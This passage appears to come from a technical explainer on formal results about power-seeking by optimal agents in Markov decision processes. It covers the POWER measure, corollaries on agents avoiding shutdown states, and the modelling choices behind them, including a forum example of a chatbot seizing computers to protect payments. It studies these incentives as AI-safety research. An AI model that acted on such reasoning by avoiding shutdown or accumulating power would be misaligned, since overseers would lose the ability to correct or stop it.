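| 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | $X$ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | $L$ |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | random door |

$L$ is best three times and $X$ only twice. In the rest of the orbit, where Start has the 3 or the 2, they are best equally often, so over the full orbit $L$ is best five times and $X$ four. The proof breaks down at the fifth row. Swapping the rewards of $L$ and $X$ there gives the sixth row, where $X$ should be best. But the random door's average also includes $X$'s reward, so it rises too, and the random door becomes the best option.

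### Avoiding any given 1-cycle

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single 1-cycle, a state in which the agent can stay forever. Suppose the agent can reach two such states with certainty. For most reward functions, all its other options together are favoured over staying in the first state. If it can also reach a third such state with certainty, the reverse statement is false.

In the proof, the small set contains only the RSD for staying in the given state, and the large set contains every other RSD. Swapping the given state with the second 1-cycle produces the copy of the small set inside the large set. Every RSD is in one of the two sets, so the condition on shared states holds however many loops and random transitions the environment has. A third 1-cycle is always non-dominated, because a reward function that gives it 1 and every other state 0 makes staying there the only best option.

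The corollary implies that agents tend not to stay in any given 1-cycle, though they may still pass through it. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room will usually have somewhere better to settle, but it may cross the middle on the way. An agent cannot pass through a terminal state, so the paper concludes that average-optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown when shutdown is a terminal state and other 1-cycles are reachable.

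This follows directly in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic one, the agent's "other options" include gambles that sometimes end in shutdown. For example, an option with a 90% chance of shutdown and a 10% chance of a better state counts as an alternative to certain shutdown. The corollary is therefore a reason to expect agents not to choose certain shutdown, but it doesn't limit the risk of shutdown they will accept.

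### How large the majority is

In the paper's sense, "most" can mean as little as half. The definition requires only that at least half of each orbit make the first set at least as likely to be optimal as the second, so splits of 18 to 6 and 12 to 12 both qualify. When one terminal state is compared with one other, each set contains a copy of the other, and every orbit splits evenly. The paper left open whether the incentive is stronger when a million different swaps satisfy the theorem than when only one does.

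Turner and Tadepalli showed that several swaps can guarantee a larger majority. They call a decision rule $n$-retargetable from one set to another if, within each orbit, there are $n$ permutations that each turn every vote for the first set into a vote for the second, with no two results the same. Every vote for the first set then produces $n$ separate votes for the second, so in every orbit

$$\text{votes for the second set}\ \ge\ n\times\text{votes for the first set}.$$

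The table for the fork shows this with $n=3$. Each row starts with an assignment that favours the left and permutes it into three that favour the right, and no assignment appears twice. The definition also covers decision rules other than choosing the best option, which makes it relevant to trained agents.

Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to average reward. If the large set contains $n$ separate copies of the small set, and the condition on shared states holds, the large set wins every vote by at least $n$ to 1, unless every member abstains. Each swap has to exchange the small set with one copy and leave the other copies unchanged, so that different swaps produce different reward functions. After the swap with the third copy, for instance, that copy is strictly better than the small set and all the other copies, so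 we can tell which swap produced the new reward function and undo it.

Turner's post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* informally describes the idea as one set of policies letting an agent do $n$ times as many things as another. For 1-cycles, this is close to a literal count. If the small set contains $k$ 1-cycles and at least $nk$ others are within reach, ending up outside the small set is favoured by at least $n$ to 1. As in the earlier count, only the ratio matters, so modelling every outcome in twice as much detail would change nothing. Adding detail to only one side would favour that side, as with Dreamland.

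When one terminal state competes with $n$ others and all rewards are different, we can say exactly how the orbit divides. The highest of the $n+1$ rewards falls in each terminal state equally often, so exactly

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the orbit makes it optimal to avoid the given state. With repeated rewards the share is at least as large, if we include ties, where avoiding the state is one of several optimal choices. In the grid of eleven squares, this gives the same 10/11 as before, but now as a share of the orbit of any reward function with eleven different values, with no need for a distribution.

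These shares become probabilities again under a symmetric distribution, which gives every member of an orbit the same weight. If the large set contains $n$ copies of the small one and there are no other options, the large set contains an optimal option with probability at least $n/(n+1)$ under such a distribution. Unlike the argument from counting terminal states, this bound also holds with loops and random transitions, as long as the copies exist.

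The guarantee can fall short of the true majority when the larger set's size isn't a multiple of the smaller's. With two terminal states against three, the larger set contains only one complete copy of the smaller one, so the theorem guarantees no more than a tie. But if all the rewards are different, the best of the five states is in the larger set for 3/5 of the orbit, a majority of 3 to 2. In the dissertation, Turner conjectures without proof that such fractional ratios hold more generally.

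## From reachable terminal states to a measure of power

The earlier table gave the expected best reward in sets of end states when rewards are uniformly distributed. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* extends this to a measure for any state, called POWER. A state's POWER is roughly how well an agent can do from that state, averaged over the goals it might have.

This follows a familiar philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives someone power because it helps with many goals, and being locked in a cell takes power away because it obstructs most of them. In an MDP, a reward function $R$ represents a goal. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted value that any policy achieves from state $s$, so it measures how well an agent can pursue that goal from there.

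### The definition of POWER

For a distribution $\mathcal D$ over reward functions with bounded rewards,

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The expectation averages over reward functions. Each reward function has its own optimal policy, so the agent in the formula knows its goal even though we don't. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent receives whatever it does. The weights on the remaining rewards sum to $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The factor in front rescales these weights to add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the rewards from the next step onwards, on the same scale as the rewards.

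In a terminal state, every later reward is $R(s)$, so POWER is the expected value of $R(s)$. With rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, that is 1/2. From Hallway, the robot can enter the best of three rooms on the next step, so POWER there is 3/4. Neither value depends on the discount rate.

At Start, the discount rate matters. The robot can have the reward of $L$ from the next step on, or the reward of Hallway once and then the best room on the right:

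$$\text{POWER}(\text{Start},\gamma)=\mathbb E\big[\max\{R(L),\ (1-\gamma)R(\text{Hallway})+\gamma\max(R(X),R(Y),R(Z))\}\big].$$

When $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the next state counts, and the robot gets the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this average rises to 4/5, the expected highest reward among four rooms. No state in this environment could have POWER above 6/7, the expected highest reward among all six states. A state would have that much POWER only if the agent could reach any state from it in one step and stay there.

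In this framework, one action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the next state is at least as high. Turning right at Start leads to a POWER of 3/4 and turning left to 1/2, so turning right seeks more. The robot loses that advantage at its next move, because every room has a POWER of 1/2. An optimal agent keeps its options open only until it can take the one it wants.

### POWER at a discount rate of 1

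To see how POWER relates to end states, we can write it in terms of the vectors $\mathbf f(\gamma)$ of discounted visits that the agent can achieve from $s$:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf r\sim\mathcal D}\left[\max_{\mathbf f}\ \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\big(\mathbf f(\gamma)-\mathbf e_s\big)\cdot\mathbf r\right],$$

where $\mathbf e_s$ is 1 for state $s$ and 0 for every other state. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $(1-\gamma)\mathbf f(\gamma)$ approaches an RSD, by the definition of an RSD. The term $(1-\gamma)\mathbf e_s$ vanishes, and dividing by $\gamma$ no longer makes a difference. There are only finitely many policies to compare and the rewards are bounded, so we can take the limit inside both the maximum and the expectation. This gives Lemma E.51 in the paper:

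$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,1)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf r\sim\mathcal D}\left[\max_{\mathbf d\in\text{RSD}(s)}\mathbf d\cdot\mathbf r\right].$$

The right-hand side is the expected value of $g^*(s)$, the best attainable average reward. We can also think of it as the average reward an agent can expect if it learns its reward function only when it arrives at $s$. Such an agent would want to arrive somewhere with many options, because it doesn't yet know which it will need.

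If the agent's only possible long-run outcomes are $n$ terminal states with independent uniform rewards, POWER is therefore $n/(n+1)$, as in the earlier table.

Outcomes that depend on chance don't count as options. A corridor that leads to $Y$ or $Z$ at random has a POWER of 1/2, the same as a single room.

The paper's main example contains three states that illustrate the measure. The first is terminal. The second is $A$ from the earlier discussion of loops, where the agent can stay or alternate with $B$, but can't stay in $B$. In the third, $C$, it can stay or move to $D$, and it can stay in $D$ too. For uniform rewards, their values are:

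| State | POWER at discount rate $\gamma$ | At $\gamma=0.5$ | At $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | $\frac12$ | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| $A$ | $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac23+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$ | 0.611 | 0.583 |
| $C$ | $\frac23$ | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The formula for $A$ comes from separating odd and even steps. On odd steps, the agent can get the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On even steps, it gets the reward of $A$, either because it stayed or because it had to come back from $B$. After rescaling, the odd steps have a total weight of $1/(1+\gamma)$ and the even steps $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. A very short-sighted agent is nearly as well placed in $A$ as in $C$, because it hardly cares about having to return.

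This ranking holds for uniform rewards, but other distributions can reverse it. If $\mathcal D$ puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 to the terminal state and 0 to everything else, the terminal state has a POWER of 1, and $A$ and $C$ have a POWER of 0. A general comparison therefore has to use orbits again.

### The link at an irreversible fork

Proposition 6.12 compares the POWER of two states, $s$ and $s'$, at $\gamma=1$. Suppose the RSDs available from $s$ contain a copy of the non-dominated RSDs available from $s'$. Then

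$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,1)\ \ge_{\text{most}}\ \text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',1).$$

The reverse statement is false if $s$ also has a non-dominated RSD outside the copy.

The proof swaps rewards as before, so whenever a distribution gives $s'$ more POWER, the permuted distribution gives $s$ more. Unlike the theorem about where agents end up, this proof needs no condition on shared states, because comparing POWER involves only the options from two states, and no third option can become the best after the swap.

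Suppose that, at an irreversible fork, one action leads to a state with a larger set of RSDs than another action does, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. The first action then tends to be optimal, by the theorem on average-optimal policies, and it also tends to lead to more POWER, by Proposition 6.12. In our fork with uniform rewards, turning right is optimal with probability 3/4 and leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, compared with 1/2 for turning left.

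The two figures of 3/4 agree only because the rewards are uniformly distributed. If each reward instead falls below $x$ with probability $x^2$, the right is still best with probability 3/4, but Hallway has a POWER of 6/7 and $L$ has a POWER of 2/3.

If $\mathcal D$ contains just one reward function, POWER at $\gamma=1$ is the best average reward for that function. Turning right then leads to more POWER exactly when the best room is on the right, so seeking POWER and acting optimally are the same at this fork. The two ideas differ once we average over several reward functions, because optimality probability measures how often an action is best, while POWER also depends on how much better it is.

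POWER changes continuously with the discount rate $\gamma$, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at $\gamma=1$ also does so for every discount rate close enough to 1. Proposition 6.6 compares states at all discount rates. Its condition is harder to meet, because one state's vectors of discounted visits must contain a copy of the other's, and these vectors include every state the agent passes through on the way.

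### When seeking POWER is a detour

An appendix to the paper gives an example in which optimal agents do not tend to seek POWER, so the tendency does not follow from the definition of POWER alone. We can reproduce the example's numbers with four states. From $s_1$, the agent must move to $s_2$ or $s_3$. From $s_2$ it can move to $s_3$, and from $s_3$ to $s_4$. It can stay in $s_2$, $s_3$ or $s_4$, but never go back.

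An agent in $s_2$ can settle in any of three states, so with uniform rewards $s_2$ has a POWER of 3/4 at $\gamma=1$. From $s_3$ it can settle in only two, which gives a POWER of 2/3. Moving to $s_2$ is therefore POWER-seeking relative to moving to $s_3$. At $\gamma=1$, $s_2$ has at least as much POWER as $s_3$ under every reward distribution, because every end state reachable from $s_3$ is also reachable from $s_2$.

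For most reward functions, though, a farsighted agent that discounts should go straight to $s_3$. If $s_3$ or $s_4$ has the highest reward, stopping at $s_2$ only delays reaching it. Stopping is worthwhile only when $s_2$ has the highest reward, which happens one time in three.

| | Move to $s_2$ | Move to $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| POWER of the next state at $\gamma=1$ | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Probability of being optimal as $\gamma\to1$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
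| Probability of being average-optimal | 1 | 2/3 |

The last row is different because average reward ignores delay. The detour doesn't lower the average, so moving to $s_2$ is average-optimal for every reward function. Moving directly to $s_3$ is also average-optimal unless $s_2$ has the highest reward. When both moves are average-optimal, discounting still favours the shorter route as $\gamma$ approaches 1, however small the loss from the delay is relative to the rewards that follow.

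When $s_2$ has the highest reward, the agent gains an average of 1/4 at every later step by going there. In the other cases, it loses about 3/8 on average by taking the detour, but only once. An agent that had to move before learning its goal would therefore go to $s_2$ if it were farsighted enough, although an agent that already knows its goal usually doesn't benefit from the extra option.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Alex Turner gives a similar example. Suppose you can teleport to anywhere on Earth except one place, and you could use a step to upgrade your teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade gives you more power, but for most destinations it is better to teleport immediately. If you could already reach 1,000 places and rewards were drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the upgrade would be optimal for only one goal in 1,001 and would raise POWER by about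 a millionth.

An irreversible fork rules out this kind of detour, because only one action leads to each set of end states. In the example, either first move can lead to $s_3$ or $s_4$, so preferring one of those end states doesn't determine which move to make.

### How POWER differs from ordinary power

POWER measures only what one agent can achieve, whereas the ordinary word "power" often means control over other people. An MDP treats everyone else as part of the environment, so a state can have high POWER because other people are helpful, because they can't resist, or because nobody else is around. In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER tends to disempower others.

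In the AXRP interview, Turner describes early work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. They measured a player's power as the best payoff that player could get against the strategies the others were using. The sum of the players' powers equals the fixed total only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, and is larger otherwise.

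Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 and a draw is worth ½. If both players always choose rock, either could win every round by switching to paper, so each has a power of 1, and the sum is 2. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, neither can get more than ½ on average, and the sum is 1. By this measure, both players can be very powerful at the same time if both play badly. Turner had no comparable result for games in which everyone can gain.

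POWER can also be high in a state where the agent has no control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that POWER doesn't separate control from luck, because a state gets a high score if it brings high rewards whatever the agent does. This is why a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, not zero, under uniform rewards. When all rewards have the same mean, we can correct for this by subtracting that mean. The remainder is what the agent gains by being able to choose, which is 0 in a terminal state and 1/4 in Hallway. When the means differ, high POWER may reflect luck as well as choice.

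The simplest of Tarsney's several definitions of power does not require averaging over a distribution of goals. Under this definition, one position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery over outcomes that the other does. This leaves many positions unranked. For example, $L$ and Hallway lead to different rooms, so neither offers every lottery that the other does.

POWER also assumes optimal play, which can make an agent look more capable than it is. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. The 2021 paper gives the example of an agent with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. Half of them lead left, to a state from which the agent can easily reach either of two terminal states. The other half lead right, to a state where one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and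 the rest lead to a fifth.

With uniform rewards, the state on the right has a POWER of 3/4 and the state on the left has 2/3. But an agent that learns by trying random actions will almost certainly never find the two special actions, so it can effectively reach only one outcome from the right, compared with two from the left.

The bounded version of POWER replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. Formally, a function takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy that the agent would actually follow. From the starting state, at $\gamma=1$, the measure gives these values:

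| What the agent knows | Bounded POWER with uniform rewards |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two special actions | 3/4 |
| Everything | 5/6 |

An agent can therefore gain bounded POWER by learning, without moving. The two measures can also rank moves in opposite orders. With the partial knowledge in the second row, bounded POWER is 2/3 after going left and 1/2 after going right, although ordinary POWER is higher on the right.

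*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) also drops the assumption of optimal play. It measures a person's power by how likely they are to attain each of many possible goals, given a model of how people actually behave. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of $k$ goals they choose has $\log_2 k$ bits of power.

### Comparison with empowerment

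Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe an older measure that doesn't refer to goals. An agent's empowerment is the most information that its actions can carry to its own sensors some number of steps later. Without noise, this is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states that the agent can bring about. If the robot can tell the rooms apart, Hallway has an empowerment of $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits, and a terminal state has none.

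Empowerment requires choosing a fixed number of steps, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* gives an example where the result keeps alternating as that number switches between odd and even. Empowerment can also miss choices made along the way. Suppose an agent chooses one of two corridors and ends up in one of two rooms. In the first building, each corridor leads to its own room. In the second, the agent can reach either room from either corridor. The agent has two possible locations at each step in both buildings, so empowerment is always one bit. At $\gamma=0.5$ with uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is about 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second, because in the second the agent can choose the corridor and the room separately. At $\gamma=1$ the corridor no longer matters, and POWER is 2/3 in both.

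Counting whole trajectories instead of final states removes this difficulty. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version of empowerment that counts trajectories, which gives one bit for the first building and two for the second. It also shows that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment may prefer an interface with endless irrelevant settings to one that lets the person achieve every goal they might have. Such settings don't affect POWER if the reward functions don't depend on them, but if every combination of settings has its own independent reward, POWER also counts each combination as an option.

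## Which environments give the result its force

The theorem applies to any finite MDP that satisfies its conditions, so its importance depends on which environments meet them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* gives several examples.

### Pac-Man, similar rooms and a vase

In the video game Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player through a maze. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but drop the usual score, so a reward function can assign any number to any state of the game. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final configuration.

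Suppose a ghost is directly to the player's left. Going left leads to one terminal state, while the other directions keep thousands of RSDs within reach. The corollary about avoiding any given 1-cycle applies, so not going left is average-optimal for most reward functions, even though few of these functions resemble the real score.

However, most of the other 1-cycles the player could end in are also game-over screens, with the player caught in a different corner or at a later stage. The ghosts keep moving during play, so the player cannot usually hold the game in a single state while alive. The corollary therefore gives most agents a reason to avoid immediate death, but not necessarily a reason to stay alive indefinitely.

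In another of the paper's examples, a robot can walk freely between three similar rooms. Suppose it can stand still anywhere. Its position consists of a room number and a place within the room, so swapping two room numbers turns the end states in one room into those in another. Rooms 2 and 3 together therefore contain two copies of the end states in room 1. The condition on shared states also holds, because pacing between several places is never better than standing in the best of them. If all the rewards are different, the best place is outside room 1 for exactly two thirds of the orbit. Many environments have this regularity because their states often consist of separate factors, and changing one factor turns one set of end states into a similar one.

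The conditions are easiest to meet for shutdown, modelled as a terminal state, because the corollary requires only two other 1-cycles that the agent can reach with certainty.

The paper's example of a robot in a room with a vase is less clear-cut. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it reduces the available options. But for each place where the robot can end up, there is one end state with the vase intact and one with it broken. Swapping "intact" and "broken" turns the set of intact end states into the set of broken ones and vice versa, so if all the rewards are different, the best end state has a broken vase for exactly half of the orbit. Waiting never lowers average reward, so the robot can always leave the vase alone for now, but half of the reward functions in the orbit make it optimal to break it eventually.

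### Why the effect needs irreversible choices

In the example with three rooms, the robot can achieve the same best average reward after any first step, because it can always turn back. The same is true whenever an agent can get from any state to any other, so all states in such an environment have equal POWER at a discount rate of 1.

For lower discount rates, Proposition 5.5 in the paper limits how much the POWER of two neighbouring states can differ. Suppose the agent can move from $s$ to $s'$ in one step with certainty, and back again in the same way. If all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then

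$$\big|\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)-\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)\big|\le(c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

To see why, suppose that an agent in $s$ steps to $s'$ and then acts optimally. It receives the reward of $s'$ on the next step, and after that it does as well as an agent that started in $s'$, one step later. Therefore

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[R(s')]+\gamma\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma).$$

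Rearranging this shows that the POWER of $s'$ exceeds that of $s$ by at most $1-\gamma$ times the difference between $\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)$ and $\mathbb E[R(s')]$. Both lie between $b$ and $c$, so their difference is at most $c-b$. Exchanging $s$ and $s'$ in the argument gives the other half of the bound.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, two such states differ in POWER by at most $1-\gamma=0.01$. By the same reasoning, the limit is $1-\gamma^k$ if the journey takes $k$ steps each way. For ten steps, this is about 0.096 at $\gamma=0.99$ and about 0.01 at $\gamma=0.999$.

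Whether an average-optimal agent has a reason to gather resources early depends on whether they will still be available later. Suppose a robot needs a spare battery to reach its best end state, and can collect it either today or next week. An average-optimal policy must collect the battery at some point, but if it will still be there next week, average reward gives the robot no reason to collect it today. If another robot might take the battery first, waiting could permanently close off some end states, so the robot has a reason to hurry. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that farsighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources.

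Whether shutdown is permanent also matters. If someone always restarts the robot after 100 steps and nothing else has changed, the robot loses only a finite amount of reward from a single shutdown, and its long-run average is unaffected. For a discounting agent, however, the delay multiplies the value of everything that follows by $\gamma^{100}$, which is about 0.37 at $\gamma=0.99$.

### Classes of decision process

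Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard way to classify MDPs by their long-run behaviour. A recurrent class is a set of states that an agent following a fixed policy keeps revisiting and never leaves. An MDP is unichain if every policy has exactly one recurrent class, and multichain if some policy has more than one.

A separate distinction concerns what the agent can undo by changing its policy:

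| Type of MDP | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating | From any state, some policy can reach any other state | The grid of eleven squares |
| Weakly communicating | As above, except for some states that the agent passes through and eventually leaves for good, whatever it does | The same grid with a one-way entrance |
| Neither | The agent can settle in separate regions with no way between them | The fork with four rooms |

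The grid is multichain because the policy of standing still everywhere has eleven recurrent classes, one for each square. It is also communicating, because the agent can get from any square to any other by switching to a different policy.

In unichain and weakly communicating MDPs, the best attainable average reward is the same from every state. Yu and Heidt note that every action then satisfies the first of the two equations for the best average, so it doesn't restrict the agent's choice. In the fork, that equation determines which branch is optimal.

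Neither a unichain MDP nor a weakly communicating one can offer a choice between terminal states. Each terminal state is its own recurrent class under every policy, so a unichain MDP can have at most one. A weakly communicating MDP can also have at most one, because the agent can't get from one terminal state to another. Even one shutdown state rules out both kinds of MDP if the agent can also avoid shutdown forever.

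Many algorithms that learn to maximise average reward nevertheless assume one of these structures. One is RVI Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar introduced it for unichain MDPs, and more recent proofs show that it also works in weakly communicating ones. These guarantees do not cover the fork, so much of the theory of average-reward learning excludes the environments where the theorem has most force.

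Work from 2026 has begun to fill this gap. Yu and Heidt's algorithm uses a map of which states can follow which to divide the environment into regions where the agent can move around freely and states that it only passes through. One learning process estimates the best average reward within each region, while another decides whether to stay in a region or leave it, and by which exit. In the fork, each room is its own region and the agent only passes through Start and Hallway, so the second process compares the rewards of $L$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. The division into regions is the same for every reward function.

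Yu and Heidt prove that, with probability 1, their algorithm produces average-optimal policies after a finite time, but they note that a single run may not supply all the necessary data. A robot that has locked itself into $X$ can learn nothing more about $L$, so the learner may need several runs or a simulator. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) addresses the same setting with methods that adjust a policy gradually. Its sampling procedure follows a policy until it has probably entered a recurrent class, then records the states visited until they probably make up the whole class.

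### How many end states shutdown counts as

As with Dreamland, the result can change if we describe shutdown in more detail. Suppose a robot can shut down in five places and can keep running forever in three others. If the reward function gives all eight outcomes different rewards, the best outcome is a shutdown for 5/8 of the orbit. If shutdown counts as a single state wherever it happens, shutdown is best for only 1/4 of the orbit.

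Several people told Turner that the results therefore depend on subjective modelling choices. Turner had once thought so too, but rejected the idea in *MDPs are not subjective* (also posted, with readers' comments, as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*). There, Turner asks why we shouldn't treat one game-over state in Pac-Man as 5 googolplex different states, which would make immediate death optimal for most reward functions.

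Turner answers that designers choose what the agent receives as input, such as camera images or game screens, and what outputs it can produce. These choices, together with how the environment works, determine the MDP, provided the input contains everything relevant to what happens next. Whether there are 5 googolplex game-over states is then a factual question about the agent's inputs, and the answer is no. Turner accepts that if there were that many, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately.

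A commenter objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the inputs and outputs. For example, a cruder Pac-Man agent might distinguish only three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and survival. Death and survival would then have one end state each, so staying alive would no longer offer more options. Turner agreed that designers could choose different encodings, but replied that the encoding of any particular agent is still a matter of fact. To predict how future agents will behave, we should consider the encodings that designers might use and the goals they might give the agent under each. Turner found it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but did not claim that this is so.

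This answers the charge of subjectivity for a given agent, but shutdown can still be more than one state. If an agent's states are camera images and the camera goes dark at shutdown, there is only one shutdown state. But if the reward function scores the condition of the world after shutdown, we need a separate state for each condition the agent might leave the world in.

Suppose a robot can arrange a house in 100 ways. In each arrangement it can either keep running or switch itself off, and the house then stays as it is. This gives 200 possible end states. Switching off immediately leads to only one of them, so doing something else is better for 199 out of every 200 assignments of different rewards. But half of the end states are shutdowns, so the robot eventually switches itself off for half of the assignments. If all the shutdowns counted as one state, this would fall to 1 in 101. Most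 assignments therefore favour avoiding immediate shutdown under either description, but whether most favour never shutting down depends on how we count the shutdown states.

### Rewards on whole histories

Turner's post quotes an objection that goes further. The forum user ofer imagined a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state. The diagram of states is then a tree that branches equally everywhere, so ofer concluded that every state has the same POWER.

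We can see the effect in a machine with a red button and a green button, which are pressed ten times in total. If the first press is red, the machine shuts down. If it is green, the machine keeps running, and the other nine presses determine which of $2^9=512$ end states it reaches. Shutting down therefore leads to one end state, while staying on can lead to 512. Adding a log that records all ten presses, including any after shutdown, gives each side 512 end states. If these all have different rewards, shutdown is best for half of the orbit.

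The same thing happens when rewards depend on a whole history instead of a state. If they depend only on what the agent observes, a red first press leads to one possible history, because the screen stays blank whichever buttons follow, while a green first press leads to 512. If rewards also depend on which buttons the agent presses, each first press leads to 512 histories and the asymmetry disappears.

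This requires the record to keep reflecting the agent's choices after shutdown. An ordinary log would stop when the machine did, again leaving one end state against 512.

In the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, ofer gave the example of a sales chatbot whose state is all the text it and the customer have written. If the chatbot can keep writing after the customer closes the browser window, POWER is again the same everywhere. Turner accepted this and concluded that most reward functions in this model give no reason to prefer one kind of text to another, because nothing in the conversation can expand or limit what the chatbot can write. If strange messages could get the chatbot shut down, the tree would no longer branch equally and the conclusion would change.

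Ofer objected that a chatbot rewarded for payments might still do best by taking control of computers and stopping anyone who interfered. Turner replied that this example shows an incentive under one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence concerns most reward functions. Ofer then suggested giving more weight to the reward functions we are more likely to encounter in real AI systems, which would tend to favour simpler ones.

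That weighting matters a lot in the two-button example. Few people would give a machine a goal that depends on a log nobody reads. If we consider only reward functions that ignore the log, all 512 versions of shutdown have the same reward, so shutdown is effectively one end state again. The asymmetry vanishes only when we count every possible assignment of rewards to full histories, because nearly all of those assignments depend on details of the log. This is a good reason not to treat such a count as a forecast of the goals real agents will have.

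### When terminal states pay nothing

Training environments often use the episodic convention described earlier, which gives terminal states a reward of zero. The permutation argument then fails, because we can no longer swap the shutdown state's reward with another state's.

If shutdown always has a reward of zero, its rank depends on the signs of the other rewards, and the effect can be large. Suppose an agent can either shut down or settle in one of ten other end states, with independent rewards spread uniformly between −1 and 1. With its reward fixed at zero, shutdown is best only when all ten rewards are negative, which happens about 0.1% of the time. If its reward came from the same distribution as the others, it would be best 1/11 of the time, or about 9%. Under Turner and colleagues' convention, the signs don't matter, because adding the same number to every reward leaves the best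 end state unchanged.

In some standard problems, optimal agents seek the terminal state. Yu and Heidt describe stochastic shortest path problems, in which the agent maximises its total reward before reaching a terminal state that gives no reward. The usual assumptions are that some policy reaches this state with probability 1 from every starting state, and that any policy that fails to do so has a total reward of minus infinity from at least one starting state. An optimal policy therefore always terminates. For example, a delivery robot that loses one point per step until it arrives should reach its terminal state as quickly as possible.

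In training, a new episode often starts when the previous one ends. If we include this restart in the model, the terminal states are no longer terminal and the agent can choose again each time. Suppose that Start and Hallway pay nothing, each room pays once, and the robot then returns to Start. A trip to $L$ takes two steps per cycle, and a trip to a room on the right takes three. The robot should turn right if

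$$\frac{\max(R(X),R(Y),R(Z))}{3}>\frac{R(L)}{2}.$$

With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, this has probability $\tfrac23\times\tfrac34=\tfrac12$. The best room is still on the right three times out of four, but the longer trip exactly cancels that advantage.

### Randomness and partial observability

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the theorem's conditions hard to meet. Randomness that is the same in every room is not a problem. Suppose every room in the fork has a light that is on or off with equal probability at each step. A robot in $L$ spends half its time in "$L$ with the light on" and half in "$L$ with the light off". Swapping these two states with the corresponding ones for $X$ gives exactly the long-run shares of time for a robot in $X$. But if the light is on for 50% of the time in $L$, 60% in $X$, 70% in $Y$ and 80% in $Z$, the long-run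 shares differ and no permutation of states can make them match. The researchers leave such "almost similar" sets to future work.

This problem arises in Pac-Man if one ghost moves at random and the state includes that ghost's position. The player might still be certain to reach one particular game-over screen by moving left into a nearby ghost. After any other move, no policy could guarantee a particular screen, because the random ghost could be almost anywhere when the game ended. No other RSD would then be a copy of the one for certain, immediate death, so the paper's argument for Pac-Man would no longer apply.

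Randomness can also make the tendency much weaker. Suppose a player who survives for now can choose among ten plans, each of which leads at random to one of 100 screens, and no two plans share a screen. If each screen's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, every plan has an expected reward close to 1/2, and the best of the ten averages about 0.54. Immediate death leads to a single screen, whose reward is higher than the best plan's expected reward about 46% of the time. If each plan led to one screen with certainty, immediate death would be best only 1/11 of the time. This averaging has less effect on goals that ignore most of the random details. For instance, if the reward depended only on how much of the maze the player had cleared, the ghost's exact position at the end would not matter.

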